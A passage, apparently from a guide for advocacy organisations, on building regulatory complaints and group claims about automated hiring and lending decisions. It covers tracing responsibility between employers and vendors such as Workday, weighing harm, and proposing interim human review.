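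The organisation should also find out who made the decisions. Workday says that employers reject applicants, and Joan's bank might blame its software supplier. Contracts, settings and update records would show who chose the rule that penalises a gap in employment. Outsiders seldom have these records, but they can tell the authority which ones to demand and for which dates.

An estimate of the harm should cover both how many people it affects and how badly. An authority that can run only one investigation might reasonably investigate ten wrongful evictions rather than a thousand late bank statements. The authority may also act sooner if the organisation proposes a measure that it can order quickly while the investigation continues, such as a human review of every refusal that involves a gap in employment.

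Joan's records still matter in a group claim, because a court that accepts the statistics may still want at least one person who can prove that the practice affected her. Workday, for example, argues that no one who joined the age-discrimination collective has shown an injury traceable to its software.
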